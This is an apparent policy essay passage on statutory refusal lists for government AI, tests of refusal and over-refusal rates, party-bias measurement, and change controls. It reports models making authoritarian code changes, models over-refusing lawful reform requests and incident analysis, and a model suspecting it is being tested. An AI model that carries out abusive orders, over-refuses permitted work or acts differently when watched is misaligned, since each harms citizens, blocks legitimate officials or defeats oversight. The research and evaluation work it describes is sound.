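Neither team studied legislators, hid which party would govern or asked which orders an AI system should refuse. Impartiality may also be easier for a participant with a small payment at stake than for a senator whose party is about to win the presidency. Weidinger and Gabriel said that experiments like theirs could not replace democratically legitimate ways of choosing the principles.

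Researchers could come closer with Bram's design by showing legislators a refusal list and telling only some of them the next president's party. If support for an item differed greatly between the two groups, its drafters would know that the wording favoured one side or that legislators believed it did. Congressional staff could run a rough version of this test in an afternoon by reading each item aloud with the parties switched.

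### Openings in Washington

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests starting with the bills that authorise the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Congress is passing fewer and fewer laws, but it still passes these every year, and adding a provision to them is easier than passing a separate bill. Congress can also consider a proposal early in a presidential term, when the next election is still hard to predict, and try again the following year if it fails.

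Congress enacted the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year in December 2025. Forethought, writing after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, still said that only a Defense Department directive governed autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time. It found no rules specifically for general-purpose AI in the military. It presented two proposals, law-following AI and a narrower ban on AI that helps undermine the constitutional order, and admitted that the ban would be hard to apply.

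The members of Congress elected in November 2026 take their seats in January 2027. Before the election, Forethought noted that the president's opponents might soon control Congress, which would give Congress more reason to supervise the executive. But an opposition majority would know which president it wanted to restrain, and he could veto its bill. Both sides would find it easier to accept a list that takes effect later and is part of the annual defence bill than one that takes effect immediately and is in a separate bill.

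Scandals can also create an opening for new rules. Congress regulated intelligence surveillance in 1978 after the Church Committee exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. Forethought advises having proposals ready for such a moment. The public wants action then, but everyone knows whose misconduct caused the outrage, so the new rule may target one leader. A proposal that members of both parties drafted before the scandal would be less likely to do that.

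The executive branch has already set a rule for its own AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought supports both requirements and suggests that Congress refine them and put them into law.

Those two requirements might survive a change of president, because either party can want truthful and neutral AI. The rest of the order is more partisan. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, so it explains neutrality largely by criticizing the other side. A Democratic president could keep the word "neutral" but use different examples, or revoke the order on the first day.

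The order also restrains companies much more than it restrains the officeholder. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments. An official can therefore tell a neutral model to find every grant that conflicts with the president's programme. The order lists no commands that government AI must refuse, and a hostile administration could even call a refusal to help overturn an election "ideological". If Congress turns the neutrality requirement into law, it should state that a model does not violate the requirement by refusing to carry out acts on a statutory list.

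## Testing the system and keeping the rule after a change of government

A statute can list the acts that government AI must refuse, but someone still has to check that the systems in use refuse them. Testers need to measure both the share of forbidden orders that a system carries out and the share of lawful orders that it blocks, because a system can get a perfect score on the first by refusing every order or on the second by obeying every order. They also need to check whether either rate depends on which party gives the order.

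Showing that a system has a low error rate takes many trials. If it makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A system that refused all of 138 forbidden orders might still carry out 2 percent of such orders in use. To show that it blocks fewer than one lawful order in a thousand, a tester would need to see it obey about 3,000 lawful orders in a row.

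### Orders a system should refuse

The most direct test of the first rate is Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval*, which the newsletter Free Systems published in March 2026. Hall wrote 138 scenarios modelled on what authoritarian governments have done, such as building mass surveillance or seeding disinformation. Some involve abuses by AI companies, such as rigging a model to hide safety problems from inspectors. The prompts had six levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, Hall asked for help directly. Harder versions used euphemisms, spread the request over several messages or placed it in a document. At the highest level, Hall asked for a routine code change that clearly served an authoritarian project.

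Five models received every scenario. AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, with none scoring its own, and Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request and every request spread over several messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most direct requests, Grok 4 complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. But all five made almost all the code changes requested. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a database of citizens' "social credit" scores without questioning the database's purpose.

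The code result matters most for a state AI because such an AI would do much of its work inside systems that other people designed. An administrator who tightened the asylum standard would also make a small technical change without explaining its purpose.

Hall did not conclude that models should judge whether every program they edit is moral. The same request can serve ordinary administration or repression, depending on facts the model cannot see. Hall also acknowledged that the test has limits. It covers only the public versions of the models, so it would not show what the head of an AI company could do by changing one. Determined users can often get past refusals that stop ordinary users. Hall had not yet compared the AI judges' scores with human ratings.

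By July the test covered 20 models and nine levels, with 103 scenarios kept out of the published set, according to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 each resisted 91.3 percent of requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted 11.7 percent and Llama 4 Maverick resisted none. The blog's breakdown by level may be unreliable, because it shows Llama 4 Maverick refusing every direct request, which is impossible if it resisted none overall.

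Other tests have also had mixed results. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses results in which most models refused over 90 percent of requests that would break the laws of war, but warns that these refusals are fragile. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) drew on more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states and found that most of 17 models would help with such operations at least some of the time. They add new cases every week, which keeps the test current. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around, so a high refusal rate should be a minimum requirement and not proof of safety.

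### Orders a system should obey

Hall's test includes only requests that Hall wanted models to resist, so it cannot measure how often they refuse legitimate orders. A model that refused 91 percent of the test's requests, as Claude Fable 5 did, might still obey every lawful order. Live in the Future overlooks this when it complains about that score and infers that safety training makes models useless.

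The blog's better evidence is an incident from July 2026. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the analysis because the evidence contained real attack code, so the staff finished it with GLM 5.2 on their own machines. A public agency could have the same trouble if its AI refused to read evidence of a crime the agency was investigating.

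Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) come closer to a measurement in *PowerBench*. They gave 24 models 576 requests for help in shifting power, none of which involved illegal means. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests when the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 percent when someone else would lose power but the user would not gain it, and 23.6 percent when the user would take power from someone else. In that last group, refusals rose from 13.8 percent when the power would be taken from an individual to 41.3 percent when it would be taken from a whole society. The models also refused requests set in government more often than average.

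Such caution may suit a public chatbot, but much lawful reform moves powers from one body to another, and an equally cautious state AI could block a legitimate reformer. The figures are only tentative evidence of this risk, because nobody checked the requests against the powers of any real office and the models answered with reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching reasoning on reduced refusals.

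Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. An officeholder whose staff send orders through an AI assistant might therefore be refused more often than one who types the orders personally.

To measure the second rate properly, an agency could collect lawful orders from past administrations of both parties. It should include some that resemble forbidden ones, such as an order to check the voter roll for duplicate addresses before posting polling cards. A panel with members from both parties would classify each order before seeing the system's answers. The agency would need to count separately any orders that divided the panel, such as orders to dismiss protected officials, because neither obeying nor refusing them is clearly an error.

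### Testing for party bias

Developers already test for political bias, but mostly in what their models write. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Each pair contained two requests for the same kind of help, written from opposite political sides, for example on Democratic and Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the model had helped both sides equally well.

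| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic graded the test with its own model, Claude, which could raise doubts about the results, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the prompt asked.

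Models may have more difficulty staying neutral in longer conversations. The company Vetto ran conversations of 26 to 30 messages in which a simulated user tested the model's neutrality. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 percent.

Political pressure can influence the choice of how to measure bias. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 was less biased than its previous models, based on its own test, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves out answers that rely on web search. Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias, so a government could impose its own.

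A system could write equally good essays for both parties and still obey one party's president more readily. Evaluators can test for this by keeping the order the same and changing only the party of the person who gives it. Martorell and colleagues did this with nationality, swapping the countries of the user and the person who would lose power. Liu and colleagues changed the country a request was about and found that Chinese-developed models refused more often when the country was China. Nobody seems to have published the same test for a president's party.

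Suppose testers write 800 lawful orders and randomly assign 400 to a president of each party. The system refuses 12 percent of one party's orders and 9 percent of the other's. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is:

√(0.12 × 0.88/400 + 0.09 × 0.91/400) ≈ 0.0217

The gap of 0.03 is therefore 1.4 standard errors. A perfectly even-handed system would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the result is weak evidence that the system treats the parties differently. With 2,000 orders per party and the same two rates, the standard error falls to 0.0097 and the gap is 3.1 standard errors. An even-handed system would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 tests.

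Testers can learn more from 400 orders by giving the system each one twice, once from each president. Suppose it refuses 32 orders from both, 16 only from the first president and 4 only from the second. The refusal rates are again 12 and 9 percent, but only the 20 orders that got different responses are evidence about party. The difference between the two presidents is (16 − 4)/√20, or 2.7 standard errors. If the system had refused 40 orders only from the first president and 28 only from the second, the rates would still differ by three points, but that difference would be only 1.5 standard errors.

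The testers should decide in advance how large a gap they will tolerate, because a big enough sample will detect gaps too small to matter. They should also run the same comparison on forbidden orders, since a system might carry out one party's abusive orders without blocking any of the other party's reforms.

Testing for bias by swapping the name on an order will miss one kind. A system that refuses every order to tighten asylum rules, whoever gives it, passes the swap test, but the orders it blocks still come mostly from one party's programme. Testers therefore also need to compare the system's refusals of real, lawful orders from each side.

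### What a successor inherits

A system can pass all these tests and still become dangerous after an election. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, explains how with a mathematical model. In the first stage, statutes, staffing and organisation set the safeguards. In the second, institutions under pressure to cut costs decide how widely to adopt AI. A successor then takes over, and is autocratic with probability δ.

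An autocratic successor might break the law openly, or might take a series of contested steps that each pass official review but together leave courts and overseers unable to restrain the executive. Agencies need fixed criteria and records to make an AI system's uncertain outputs legally defensible. The criteria and records also help overseers catch open violations, but officials who work with the criteria every day learn exactly what will pass review.

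Let *x* be the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and *k* the degree to which agencies have standardised that review, from 0 to 1. In the model's simplest form, the chance that the lawful-looking route succeeds under an autocrat is:

1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η*xk*))

Better safeguards reduce both μ₀, the danger that would exist without a standardised system, and η, the extra danger that the system creates.

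For any level of risk that people consider too high, the formula gives the critical share of decisions going through the system, above which the risk exceeds that level. With a limit of 20 percent and invented values of 0.05 for μ₀, 0.5 for η and 0.8 for *k*, the critical share is about 43 percent. If safeguards cut η in half, it rises to about 87 percent. A government could easily cross the limit without noticing, because no single expansion of the system has to look like a constitutional decision.

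**More codification can raise the risk.** The first rules and records deter many open violations, but each further round deters fewer. Meanwhile, standardisation keeps making it easier to abuse power in ways that look lawful. The next table uses the same μ₀ and η, an *x* of 0.6, and a probability of successful open abuse that starts at one half with no codification and falls rapidly as codification increases.

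| Codification, *k* | Open abuse succeeds | Lawful-looking route succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.57 | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 31% |

In this example, the total risk is lowest a little past the halfway point. The position of the minimum depends on the invented values, and sometimes there is no reversal. Peterson acknowledges that codification could also make the lawful-looking route harder if it settled enough of the disputed legal questions.

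When Peterson separates the two parts of codification, better records for overseers always reduce the risk, while more standardised criteria for insiders always increase it. A short refusal list is fairly consistent with this result because it covers clear violations, where codification helps most. A manual meant to settle every contested order in advance would be more likely to take codification past the point where it starts to do harm.

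Adoption is hard to undo. Pressure to save money leads agencies to send more decisions through the system. They don't have enough staff to review every uncertain case, so wider use also forces them to standardise more. The savings arrive quickly, while new safeguards may need legislation, independent staff and money. When the pressure ends, a later democratic government inherits the whole arrangement. A larger system costs more to dismantle, and each further repair brings a smaller benefit. Under the model's assumptions, that government makes some repairs but rationally stops before the risk falls back below the threshold, even though it would have built a safer system if it had started from scratch.

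All of this is theory without data. Peterson assumes that the institutions adopting AI care about democracy's survival, which probably makes the model too optimistic about governments that expect to benefit from a weak system. If the model is right, researchers should find that, after a change of government, contested actions that passed official review are more common where AI already covered more of the work.

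The three safeguards in the model are limits on how much political officials can put through the system, a reviewing body separate from the agency that acts on the review, and fast remedies when an action is challenged. All three depend on institutions that a new officeholder may want to weaken.

### Who may change the system

An obedience rule that the officeholder can change without anyone else's approval fails the veil test, because a would-be autocrat could delete it on their first day in office. But a system that nobody can correct would also be dangerous, because voters would have no remedy if its rule contained a drafting mistake or its developer had trained it badly.

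It may be technically possible to build a model that can be stopped but not exploited. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a game with marshmallows as the reward. In one version, the user told the model to act when waiting would earn more. In the other, the user told it to wait when acting would earn more. A model that obeys the first instruction is exploitable, and one that obeys the second is stoppable. Seven models mostly obeyed both, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted the first and obeyed the second, and they did so in all 20 trials of each version.

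Obeying an instruction about marshmallows is very different from obeying an order to enforce martial law, and the models had no tools to take real actions. Still, obedience to the instruction to wait rose from 5 percent in Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 percent in Opus 4.7. An agency that tested the older version would have learned almost nothing about the newer one, so testers need to repeat every test after each update. Opus 4.6 also often described the instruction as a test or a manipulation, and a government AI that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real work.

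The law could let an officeholder switch the system off without anyone else's consent, provided that human staff could take over essential services such as paying pensions. The officeholder would need someone else's consent to loosen the rule, retrain the model or install a replacement.

That consent has to cover more than the model. Liu and colleagues point out that every copy of a model carries the restrictions trained into it, but not those in the provider's own service. An agency that runs its own copy therefore loses the service restrictions and could retrain the model to remove the others. Operating instructions matter too, because Anthropic found that they can noticeably change even-handedness, and its business customers can configure Claude to reflect their own views. A test of the public chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how a ministry's version will behave.

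**Joint approval** could stop a harmful change before it takes effect. A change might need the agreement of the agency and of a legislative committee on which both parties have a veto. The existing rule would stay in force if they disagreed. An opposition could exploit that by blocking necessary repairs until it won concessions on something else. Urgent security fixes that don't change the refusal list could take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless approved.

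**Public change logs** let courts, journalists and legislators learn of a change in time to act, although the logs cannot block it. Each entry would record who made the change, why, and how both error rates moved. It would also include a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the system's files that changes if anyone alters them, so inspectors could check that the version in use is the one that passed testing. An outside body would have to keep a copy of the log, and secret military systems would need a log that at least a legislative committee could read. A ten-day wait between the entry and the change would make the log much more useful.

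Using **several suppliers**, all bound by the same refusal list, limits the damage from one company's bad update or hidden loyalty. But their systems may share weaknesses. If each of three systems had an independent 10 percent chance of carrying out a forbidden order, all three would do so 0.1 percent of the time. If they all failed for the same reason, that figure could be as high as 10 percent. Peterson warns that systems often share tools and training data, and the five models in Hall's test came from five companies but failed together on code.

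**Scheduled review** keeps a protected rule from becoming permanent. Legislators could examine the error rates and the party gap in the second year of each presidential term. Any change to the list would take effect after the next election. The list should remain in force if legislators fail to act, because otherwise a would-be autocrat's allies could end it by not voting. Legislators could also consider whether AI should do less. Since shrinking a large system is expensive, the original contract could set aside money for returning some of its work to people.
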